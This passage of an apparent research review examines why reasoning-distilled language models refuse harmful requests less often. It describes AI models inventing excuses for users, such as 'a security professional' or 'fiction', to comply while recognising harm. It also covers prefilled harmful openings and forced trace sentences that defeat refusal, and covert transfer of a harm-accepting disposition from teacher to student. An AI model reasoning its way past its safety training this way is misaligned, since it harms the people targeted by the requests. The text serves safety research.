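Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by extending safety training beyond the first few tokens. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway through. When they supplied the first 10 tokens of a harmful answer, the new version gave a harmful response 2.9% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the original. It also kept more of its refusal after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, giving harmful responses 2.1% of the time after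 training on the dialogue data and 3.8% after the SQL data. The shallow-alignment explanation predicts these results, but the new version had also been trained on more refusals, and Qi and colleagues don't report a control trained on the same requests with ordinary refusals.

A more recent method constrains particular tokens instead of positions. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its pretrained counterpart gave every token while reading safe responses to harmful requests. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising these 50 tokens' scores at every step cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the 50 selected tokens increased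 harmful compliance only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

Their training method, PACT, penalizes a model when its probabilities for these tokens move away from those of the original chat model. They tested it mainly on data that contained some harmful examples. After training on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 71.3% of the StrongREJECT requests without PACT and 9.3% with it. PACT barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, which was 80.9% instead of 81.7%. Qi and colleagues' constraint held harmful compliance to 10.9% in the same test, but accuracy was only 56.0%. In a separate test on news classification, harmful compliance was 36.7% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 25.9% with the penalty limited to the 50 tokens. Weighting the tokens and changing the reference probabilities to keep harmful training text from distorting them lowered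 the rate further, to 5.8%.

This is good evidence that much of the refusal behaviour depends on a small set of words. It is weaker evidence that their position matters, because PACT applies its penalty throughout the answer. However, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the scores of these words fell sharply at the first four positions under ordinary training, and much less with PACT.

The PACT experiments provide almost no evidence on whether the method preserves refusal when the training data is harmless. In the one comparison without harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning on news classification left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harmful compliance on StrongREJECT at 1.3%, compared with 1.6% before training, so there was no loss of refusal for PACT to prevent. Wang, Shi and colleagues used LoRA and a narrow task, two conditions under which refusal often survives fine-tuning.

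### Openings in reasoning models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training on short answers to ordinary instructions or on deliberately harmful data. Guo and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, and the answers in Qi and colleagues' harmless datasets are summaries, queries and short maths solutions. None of these experiments trained a model on long reasoning traces, so we can only infer that a changed opening leads to a harmful answer at the end of a trace.

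Early positions also seem to matter in reasoning models, though in a different way. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could predict whether four open reasoning models would refuse by using the models' activations at the first token of the trace, but hardly at all by using the token itself. After about the first 20% of the trace, further reasoning rarely changed the outcome. If this also holds for distilled students, the start of a trace still largely determines whether they refuse, but constraining its wording might not protect refusal, because a trace that starts with "Okay" can lead to either refusal or compliance. *SAFEPATH* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" on harmful requests and leaves the rest of the trace unconstrained.

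Developers can also train refusal that does not depend on the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the original model stays high throughout responses to harmful requests. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation before answering. The divergence between its safety-trained and unaligned versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Students distilled from such models might keep more of their refusal, but s1.1 and OpenThinker started from an ordinary chat model.

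Reasoning can also protect a model when its final answer starts badly. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, was given the beginning of a harmful response. It gave harmful answers to 35.2% of the AdvBench requests in its fast-thinking mode and to none in its slow-thinking mode. Distilled models in general did not get the same benefit from slow thinking, and became less safe in both modes. A weaker tendency to open with a refusal could explain the loss in the fast mode. In the slow mode, the student can recognise the problem and refuse at any point in its reasoning trace, so the explanation must also account for what it writes there.

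## Reasoning that leads the student to comply

According to the self-jailbreaking explanation, the student's own reasoning trace leads it to comply instead of refusing. Yong and Bach define self-jailbreaking as reasoning by which a model gets around its own safety training and then helps with a harmful request, even though the user has given no excuse for the request and has not attempted a jailbreak.

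One of their examples is s1.1-7B's response to the request for a plan to steal customers' credit card details. The trace describes credit card theft as a serious crime and mentions a need to be careful. It then suggests that the user may be "a security professional trying to test defenses", although nothing in the request indicates this. It soon starts planning an outline, and the final answer contains one.

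### How many harmful answers follow an excuse

Yong and Bach counted such excuses by splitting each trace into numbered sentences and having GPT-5 list the ones that rationalise answering. They checked its output against 250 traces (nearly 8,300 sentences) that they had labelled by hand. When GPT-5 flagged a trace as containing an excuse, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that contained one. It was slightly less accurate at identifying the exact sentences.

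Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one excuse, so self-jailbreaking could account for a substantial share of the compliance but not all of it. s1.1-7B answered 80.2% of the requests. Even if excuses preceded 60% of those answers, the top of the range, and the model would have refused every time without them, it would still have answered 32% of the requests, far more than its starting checkpoint did. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the remaining cases.

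In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the instructions to GPT-5 define an excuse as something a model writes when it "clearly understands that the request is harmful", so GPT-5 was less likely to count a trace that never mentioned harm. Yong and Bach also asked three of the models whether each StrongREJECT request was safe or unsafe. They answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time, but every request in that set is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

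*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models recognise the harm. The researchers used separate judges for the answer and the trace, with 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes many jailbreak attempts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the risk in its trace but answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

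These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's mostly because Mao and colleagues use a broader definition. In over 55% of their cases, the model decided that adding a warning was enough and answered without inventing a motive for the user. Their category closest to Yong and Bach's definition, benign reframing, made up 41% of DeepSeek-R1's cases, or about 38% of all its unsafe answers, which is within the 20–60% range. The prompts also differ. A jailbreak prompt often comes with a cover story, so in some of these traces the model may have accepted the user's excuse instead of inventing one.

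### Regenerating the excuse

An excuse might cause the model to comply, or it might only accompany a decision the model has already made. Yong and Bach tried to find out which by replacing excuses and measuring how the model's activations changed.

For this they needed a measure of compliance and a measure of perceived harmfulness. They gave s1.1-7B's starting checkpoint system prompts that told it either to help with everything or to refuse everything. From its helpful answers and its refusals they computed a compliance direction, by much the same subtraction as for the refusal direction. For perceived harmfulness, the system prompts told the model to classify every request as unsafe or every request as safe. The score at layer $l$ is then

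$$s_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at the end of a sentence, $v_l$ is the direction at that layer, and $\lVert V\rVert$ is the length of the directions from all layers joined into one vector. The effect of a sentence is the score after it minus the score before it, averaged over the layers.

Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as an excuse, Yong and Bach paused the trace and had the model regenerate the sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. Everything before the sentence stayed the same, so any difference in the scores had to come from the sentence. In 102 hand-checked cases, the excuses raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by +0.1, both indistinguishable from zero within the reported margins.

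They also measured six types of excuse separately, and all six had the same two effects.

| Type of excuse | What the trace supposes | Compliance | Perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign intent | The user has a legitimate reason | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Hypothetical situation | The question is not about real life | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Positive outcome | Answering could do some good | +3.2 | −3.3 |
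| Legal exception | The act may be legal where the user lives | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Education | The user wants to learn or do research | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Fiction | The answer is for a story or game | +2.9 | −3.0 |

The margins of error on the compliance scores are between 0.7 and 1.0, so most of the differences in that column may be noise. Speculation about the law lowered perceived harmfulness clearly less than the other types did. This makes sense, because an act can be legal somewhere and still hurt people.

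The regeneration test shows that excuses change the model's activations, but it doesn't show how often they change the answer. A sentence that describes the user as a security professional would almost certainly change perceived harmfulness. Yong and Bach don't report how many traces with a replaced sentence ended in a refusal, and the model may write a new excuse two sentences after the replaced one.

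Two of their other experiments measured behaviour more directly. In one, they added the perceived-harmfulness direction to s1.1-7B's activations just after an excuse, and the model refused more often as they increased the strength. In the other, they attached s1.1-7B's excuses to the StrongREJECT requests and gave the combined text to ordinary chat models. The excuses made s1.1-7B's own starting checkpoint, as well as Gemma and Llama models, answer more of the requests. An excuse can therefore make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

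But s1.1-7B is already inclined to comply before it writes any excuse. At the last token of a harmful request, its compliance score is far higher than that of its starting checkpoint. Yong and Bach hypothesise that reasoning training makes the model more compliant, and that the model then plays down the harm so that it can comply. If so, the excuses are an intermediate step, and the original cause is whatever made the model more compliant. Self-jailbreaking alone does not explain why training on maths would increase compliance.

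### Did the student copy its excuses?

Mao and colleagues found that the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, makes such excuses itself, so the student might have learned them by imitation. To check, Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for words and phrases that often appear in excuses, such as "maybe the user", "hypothetical", "fiction" and "curious", and found none. They call self-jailbreaking emergent because nobody could have predicted it from the training data.

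The missing phrases make it very unlikely that s1.1-7B learned its excuses word for word. It could still have copied the form of the reasoning, since students can imitate a teacher's style very closely. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training, for instance by writing "wait" and starting again. After training on Kimi K3's traces, which contained 0.23 such events per 1,000 tokens, its rate fell to 0.27.

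A trace for a hard maths problem typically goes through one assumption or method after another until something leads to an answer. The excuses in the credit card example have the same form. The trace starts with the assumption that the user is a security professional, moves to the objection that the plan would involve an attacker, and continues with "Alternatively, maybe". The student may have learned from maths to treat an objection as an obstacle to work around, and to keep going until it has an answer. If so, self-jailbreaking would be a mixture of imitation and generalisation, because the student copies the procedure but generates new content for it. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the missing phrases and the students' close imitation of style.

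A search for phrases could also miss a subtler form of transfer. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to put people at risk for a business objective. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Students then trained on the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

Tang and Yen tested the students on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its objective and people's safety. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher chose safety 31.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. Part of this gap came from the tokens at which the two teachers would have continued differently. These made up about 2% of all tokens and were often ordinary words. When Tang and Yen left them out of the training loss, the gap shrank from 27.7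 to 19.6 points. Leaving out the same number of random tokens barely changed it. With teachers built from a Mistral model, the transfer was weaker and depended on the student.

A teacher can therefore pass on a disposition through text that never mentions it. It is less clear whether a teacher's readiness to answer harmful requests spreads this way. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the students on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. But the two Qwen teachers barely differed on those benchmarks either (one complied with 5.5% of the HarmBench requests and the other with 5.0%), so they had almost no difference to pass on.

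Models trained with reinforcement learning can also be used to test whether the excuses come from imitation, because these models have no teacher's traces to copy. Yong and Bach list two, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning and UniReason, and both write excuses for complying. Yong and Bach conclude that the behaviour occurs across training methods, which would mean that copying can't fully explain it.

Both models may have had the habit before their further training, which weakens the evidence from them. Nemotron is a further-trained version of one of DeepSeek's students, so it could have inherited the habit from distillation. UniReason is a better test because its developers trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on 47,000 maths problems. However, Mao and colleagues found that the public Qwen3-14B model already identifies risks and then answers anyway. If UniReason began from that version,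 reinforcement learning may only have preserved the habit.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't always weaken refusal. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models rewarded for outputs a program can verify, such as correct maths answers or working code, kept their safety behaviour on five adversarial benchmarks. The main evidence against simple copying is therefore the phrase search in the s1.1 data.

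A student model may make similar excuses to its teacher's without having learned them from it. In Mao and colleagues' study, benign reframing accounts for 41% of DeepSeek-R1's cases and 39% of those of its student, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and their shares of warnings are just as close. But three Qwen3 models that did not learn from DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same mix, with 37–39% benign reframing. The similarity between the teacher and student may just reflect how reasoning models in general respond to these prompts.

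### Training on worse reasoning

If students learn a way of reasoning from their training traces, then changing the reasoning in those traces should change how much the students' refusal weakens. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Backfires* on eight open models with LoRA. They measured harmful compliance on HEx-PHI and counted a response as harmful if GPT-4.1 scored it 3 or more out of 5.

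The first experiment tested whether training on reasoning in particular raises harmful compliance, or whether any training on word problems does. One set of models was trained on the usual GSM8K problems and solutions, and another on a copying control with the same stories but questions that needed no reasoning. For example, after reading that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, the model had to say what she sold ("clips"). Harmful compliance rose by 5.27 percentage points on average after the GSM8K training and fell by 0.05 points after the copying control.

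The next experiment varied the quality of the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini edited longer, model-written GSM8K solutions in two ways. In the shortcut version, the traces contained guesses justified after the fact, reliance on familiar patterns or confident claims without support. For the cleaned version, it removed such passages. Both versions kept the same final answers and had similar lengths. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points.

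| Model | GSM8K | Copying control | Cleaned traces | Shortcut traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.8 | −0.6 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +7.2 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | −4.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.7 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.6 | +13.3 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
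| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |
| Average | +5.3 | −0.05 | +1.8 | +14.9 |

The average of −0.05 for the copying control combines large changes in both directions. Six models became safer, while Mistral-7B and Mixtral became more compliant even though they had only learned to copy a phrase. But GSM8K training left every model 3 to 11 points more compliant than the copying control did, so the difference between the two kinds of training is more consistent across models than the effect of either one.

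That difference might not come from the reasoning itself. The copied answers are a single short sentence, while GSM8K solutions take several steps. The control therefore changed the length and format of the answers as well as removing the reasoning, and it gave the models far fewer tokens to learn from. It does rule out the wording of maths stories alone as the cause of the increase.

GSM8K also did little damage to most of these models to begin with. Compliance rose by more than 10 points only in Mistral-7B and Mixtral. Cao and colleagues used the same 10-point threshold when they found that GSM8K left refusal intact in all but one of their models. Training on plain arithmetic or on a mixed set of maths problems raised compliance by only about one point on average, so harder data seemed to do more harm. But these two datasets have about 400 and 500 examples, compared with more than 7,400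 in GSM8K, so Yan and colleagues can't attribute the difference to difficulty alone.

The comparison between cleaned and shortcut traces is better controlled, and the effect is larger. Seven of the eight models became more compliant after training on shortcut traces than after training on cleaned ones, and in three of them the difference exceeded 20 points. Five models became safer after training on the cleaned traces. Yan and colleagues also repeated the comparison on subsets of the data that differed in features such as text length and sentence complexity. The gap stayed between 21 and 29 points each time, so such differences are unlikely to be the cause.

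Mixtral and OLMo2-1B don't fit this account. Mixtral's compliance rose by 29.2 points after training on cleaned traces, more than after ordinary GSM8K and nearly as much as after the shortcut traces. It seems to lose refusal after almost any fine-tuning. OLMo2-1B's compliance changed little after training on either version of the traces.

It is also unclear how closely the shortcut traces resemble real distillation data. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to inject a "misbehavior style", which makes this experiment closer to deliberate training on bad habits than to ordinary distillation. Yan and colleagues found the shortcut patterns in Qwen3-4B's own maths traces, but defined them very broadly. One trace raises the question of whether a cyclist's rest counts towards the distance travelled and correctly answers that it doesn't. The detector labelled this a minor case of fabrication or rationalisation,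 though many teachers would consider it checking one's work.

The experiment also lacks a run on the unedited traces, which would have shown whether ordinary model-written traces contain enough bad habits to weaken refusal or whether the damage comes from what GPT-4o-mini added. It still shows that the kind of reasoning in maths solutions can affect how a model handles harmful requests, even when the training data contains no harmful requests. This supports the idea that students generalise a procedure, which they can do without copying excuses.

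### The first sentence of the trace

Stronger evidence for imitation comes from the start of the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied when in its reasoning a model settles on refusing or complying. They gave four reasoning models about 2,400 harmful and borderline prompts, sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

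Answers vary less when they share a reasoning trace, which suggests that the trace influences the answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation was 0.212 across all answers to a prompt and 0.108 among answers that shared a trace. Some of that drop is statistical, because five samples tend to vary less than 25. Results for individual prompts are stronger evidence. For a request to teach someone identity theft, three traces led to a refusal in all ten repeats, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten.

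Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the sentence in a reasoning trace that decides whether the model complies or refuses. They kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model rewrite the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. They tested 32 prompts per model, choosing prompts for which some traces ended in compliance and others in refusal. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often became fixed after one sentence. It became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies.

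They then forced R1-Distill-Llama-8B to begin with particular sentences and sampled 15 completions of each. They gave the same openings to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another student of DeepSeek-R1. The table lists some of these openings, shortened, with their average compliance scores.

| Request | Opening of the trace | Llama-8B student | Qwen-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
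| Teach identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Make a hoax website | "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Make a hoax website | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Insult a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Insult a classmate | "the user is asking for help" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

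The paired openings mean nearly the same thing, but one takes on the task and the other describes a person asking for it. Yamaguchi and colleagues list 28 openings for six requests. In nine, somebody "is asking" for the content, and none of these scored above 0.07 in the Llama student or 0.15 in the Qwen student. Scores for openings that take on the task vary more, but they include all the highest ones.

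This suggests one way maths traces could weaken refusal. A maths trace naturally starts with the problem, for example with "Okay, so I need to find", and solving it doesn't require discussing the person who set it. A student that starts its response to a harmful request the same way has begun with the kind of sentence that tends to lead to compliance. Yong and Bach print five traces from s1.1 models that ended in harmful answers. Four begin with "I need to", and the fifth is written as if the model were the user, with "I have this friend". A version of s1.1-7B that they also trained on safety examples begins its printed refusal with "Okay, so the user is asking". These are only a few selected examples, but the pattern would be easy to check by counting the openings of all the s1.1 traces.

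The two students started from different models but share a teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Openings from one student also affected the other, which supports the idea that both learned by imitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both may have inherited the link between certain openings and refusal from DeepSeek-R1. However, they did not test DeepSeek-R1, try openings from the Qwen student on the Llama student, or test a student of a different teacher. Such a student might have reacted the same way, because any language model might tend to continue "I need to create a hoax website" with a plan for one.

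Yan and colleagues have some evidence that openings also affect unrelated models. They began the reasoning of their eight models with a statement either for or against shortcuts, and the statements for shortcuts led to about 10 points more harmful compliance on average. However, those statements are close to instructions, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues' openings only restate the request.

Even if the students inherited this link, it may not apply to s1.1-7B. DeepSeek's training set included general tasks, so its students may have been trained on R1's responses to sensitive requests. The s1.1 models could have learned to open with "I need to" from their maths and science questions, but they are unlikely to have learned how R1 opens a refusal from them.

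R1-Distill-Llama-8B is one of the nine models in which Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking. On prompts where the first sentence of its reasoning determines whether it complies, an excuse several sentences later can't be the cause, and probably only explains a choice the model has already made. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's responses were unusually split between refusing and complying, so excuses may still matter on others. To find out, one could remove every excuse from a trace while keeping its first sentence, and count how often the model then refuses.

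## What happens when the student answers without thinking

A bad opening sentence or an excuse in the trace can only affect a student that writes a trace, so researchers can measure the trace's effect by making the student answer without one, using the same weights. If the student goes back to refusing, its weights still support refusal and something about the trace leads it to comply. If it keeps answering harmful requests, the new weights are enough to cause the problem without any reasoning. This test has confounds, but it separates changed weights from harmful reasoning better than any other.

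### Skipping, cutting and stretching the trace

Researchers skip the reasoning trace by inserting its opening and closing markers with nothing in between, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking. They shorten a trace by cutting it off partway and inserting the closing marker there. Qwen3 models have a built-in prompt tag that produces an empty thinking block.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the thinking block of DeepSeek's six students in three ways. They left it empty, filled it with a stock sentence saying that the model can answer without much thought, or made it longer. To make it longer, they deleted the closing marker whenever the student produced it, sometimes adding "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to the StrongREJECT requests.

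| Student | Normal thinking | Empty block | Stock sentence | Forced to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

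The empty block made nearly every response safe, but the answers themselves improved less than the table suggests. The judge read the trace together with the answer, and an empty block contains no trace that could be judged unsafe. When Jiang and colleagues judged the two parts separately for these students and their teacher, 22.4% of the StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. Still, 36.5% of the answers were unsafe with normal thinking, compared with 5% or fewer of the responses with an empty block.

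These results also can't show how much distillation reduced refusal. Five of the six students did not start from chat models, so distillation probably taught them the refusals they give with an empty block.

### Splitting the loss for one student

Estimating how much of the loss depends on reasoning also requires the starting checkpoint's refusal rate. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for four students that all began as chat models. GPT-4o judged whether each response to StrongREJECT was a refusal.

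Let $R_0$ be the starting checkpoint's refusal rate, $R_T$ the student's rate with normal thinking and $R_E$ its rate with an empty block. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R_0 - R_T}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(R_E - R_T)}_{\text{recovered without thinking}} + \underbrace{(R_0 - R_E)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 95.2% of the requests. OpenThinker-7B, which started from it, refused 37.3% with normal thinking, a loss of 57.9 percentage points. With an empty thinking block, it refused 79.8%. Skipping the reasoning therefore recovered 42.5 points, or 73% of the loss. The remaining 15.4 points, or 27%, are an estimate of the loss that does not depend on reasoning.

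| Student | Starting checkpoint | Normal thinking | Empty block | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 | 73% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 46.0 | 88.5 | 87% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 99.2 | more than all |

OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B started from the same chat model and lost similar amounts of refusal. When they answered without a reasoning trace, OpenThinker recovered most of its lost refusal, while s1.1 recovered less than half. So two students with nearly the same harmful compliance rate can have lost refusal in different ways. The s1.1 result fits Yong and Bach's finding that the smaller s1.1-7B is already inclined to comply before it starts to reason.

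The results for R1-Distill-Llama-70B show that the calculation can attribute too much to the trace. With an empty thinking block, this student refused more often than its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The difference is small on StrongREJECT but large on the jailbreak prompts of WildJailbreak, where the starting model refused 19.5% and the student refused 28.3% with normal thinking and 89.1% with an empty block. The starting model did not give these extra refusals, so they cannot be its old behaviour returning. Either distillation taught this student to refuse when it answers directly, or the empty block itself encourages refusal. The same cause could explain some of the recovery in the other students.

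The recovered part also depends on the weights, since the new weights generate the trace. The starting checkpoint might also refuse less if it had to reason first. Suppose that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 80% of the requests when told to think step by step before answering. Some of the 42.5 points would then be an effect of reasoning in general, which distillation exposes by making the student reason every time. Zhao and colleagues did not test the starting checkpoint this way.

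### Replacing the trace with a summary

Zhao and colleagues also put a GPT-4o summary of each trace in the thinking block. OpenThinker-7B then refused 50.8% of the requests, far fewer than with an empty block. When they added the first sentence of the original trace before the summary, refusal fell to 37.5%, almost exactly the rate with the full trace.

OpenThinker-32B behaved similarly. It refused 65.0% with the summary, 52.3% with the first sentence added and 46.0% with the full trace. In s1.1-32B, adding the sentence only lowered refusals from 54.0% to 52.3%. For the two OpenThinker models, a summary and one original sentence had most of the effect of a trace thousands of tokens long. This fits what Yamaguchi and colleagues found about opening sentences in DeepSeek's students. GPT-4o may have made the summaries more cautious than the original traces, which could explain why adding the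 student's own first sentence made such a difference.

### What else an empty block changes

An empty block also makes the student answer much as the original chat model did, without reasoning first. Distillation trained the student on answers that follow a trace, so the change in its behaviour may be largely confined to that format. Refusal would then return because the student is answering in the original model's format again, even if its reasoning had contained no excuses for complying. The shallow-alignment explanation also predicts this recovery, so the recovery alone does not show that self-jailbreaking was the cause.

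The summaries are useful here because the block is not empty, and refusal still changes with what it contains. The stock sentence in the *SafeChain* experiment is useful for the same reason. It leans towards answering, yet five of the six students gave safe responses at least 94% of the time. A short trace that doesn't discuss the request seems to weaken refusal only slightly, at least on plain harmful requests.

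Yan and colleagues found signs that an empty thinking block can act as a cue to refuse. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) focus on the empty block as the model chooses the first token of its response. Disabling those heads weakened the internal refusal signal at that position more than disabling random heads did. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the heads still focused on the block, but the average refusal signal at the same position fell by 44% in the later layers. Maths training can therefore weaken the refusal signal even when the model doesn't think. However, Qwen3's developers trained it to use empty blocks, so the cue may be weaker or absent in a student trained only on full reasoning traces.

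Less thinking also makes a model less capable, which can look like better safety if the judge scores how useful a harmful answer is. With an empty thinking block, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 39.0% to 16.0% for OpenThinker-7B and from 71.6% to 41.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Counting refusals avoids most of this problem, as long as the judge doesn't mistake a useless answer for a refusal. But s1.1-32B recovered the smallest share of its refusal and was the only one of the four students whose MMLU-Pro accuracy rose without thinking (from 43.8% to 48.4%), though with four students this could easily be a coincidence.

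Unfinished answers can also distort the comparison, because a model with a long trace may never reach its answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) obtained a final answer from the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B for only 63.8% of the requests in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although the model had not refused anything more. In a study that counts refusals, missing answers have the opposite effect and exaggerate how much refusal a thinking model has lost.

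### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Qwen3's thinking switch allows a cleaner comparison, because the developers trained the model for both modes. Yan and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with thinking off and on, and the table gives their harmful compliance rates in percent.

| Model | HEx-PHI | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 → 22.9 | 13.5 → 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 → 15.7 | 14.5 → 19.0 |
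| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 → 23.1 | 4.5 → 30.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 → 14.1 | 10.5 → 15.3 |

Thinking made every model more compliant on both benchmarks, and the 32B model's compliance rate on HEx-PHI tripled. Thinking also raised that model's maths accuracy from 11.7% to 42.9%, so some of the rise in compliance might come from more competent harmful answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B helps test this explanation because its maths accuracy was about 42% in both modes, and its compliance on HEx-PHI still nearly doubled with thinking on.

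Other teams found smaller effects in the same family. On WildJailbreak, Mao and colleagues measured increases of 6.0 points for the 8B model, 3.3 for the 14B and 10.6 for the 32B. Latif and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found increases of 1.7 to 9.1 points in unsafe final answers. The 1.7-point increase, for the 8B model, could be due to chance.

These numbers may understate the effect of reasoning, because Qwen3 does not stop reasoning completely when thinking is off. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. It may write much less in response to a harmful request.

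The effect on Qwen3 is mostly far below the 42.5 points that both OpenThinker models recovered. It also can't be split into a reasoning part and a remainder, because none of these studies compares Qwen3 with an earlier chat model that its developers then distilled. The Qwen3 results do show that a reasoning trace can increase harmful compliance without any change in the weights.

*SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made mid-sized ones safer, with more refusals and answers that were less actionable. The mid-sized result conflicts with the findings of the other three teams, who all tested models between those two sizes. *SafeRBench* uses its own measures of risk, which may explain part of the disagreement.

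### Models that refuse more when they think

Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant overall, but it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more, which suggests that reasoning itself does not cause harmful compliance. In all four models, 70–97% of the prompts had the same majority outcome in both modes, so the reasoning trace changed the result for only a minority.

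The likely reason is that GPT-OSS-20B was trained to apply safety rules in its trace, while a student distilled on maths was not. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on examples that recall and apply these rules in the trace, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that takes safety into account. When asked about equipping a fentanyl laboratory, the model identified the request in its trace as disallowed under a policy on illicit behaviour, and refused.

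The amount of reasoning has a less consistent effect on safety than its content. Ri and colleagues found that cutting traces short lowered compliance with harmful requests in most of their models, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports more refusals when poorly aligned reasoning models have to answer early. But forcing DeepSeek's students to keep thinking also made them safer, raising R1-Distill-Llama-70B's share of safe responses from 55.3% to 86.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gives the student a chance to reconsider. Safety improved even though the judge also read the longer trace, which had more room for unsafe content. Ri and colleagues saw little change when they forced their four models to continue past the natural end of the trace.

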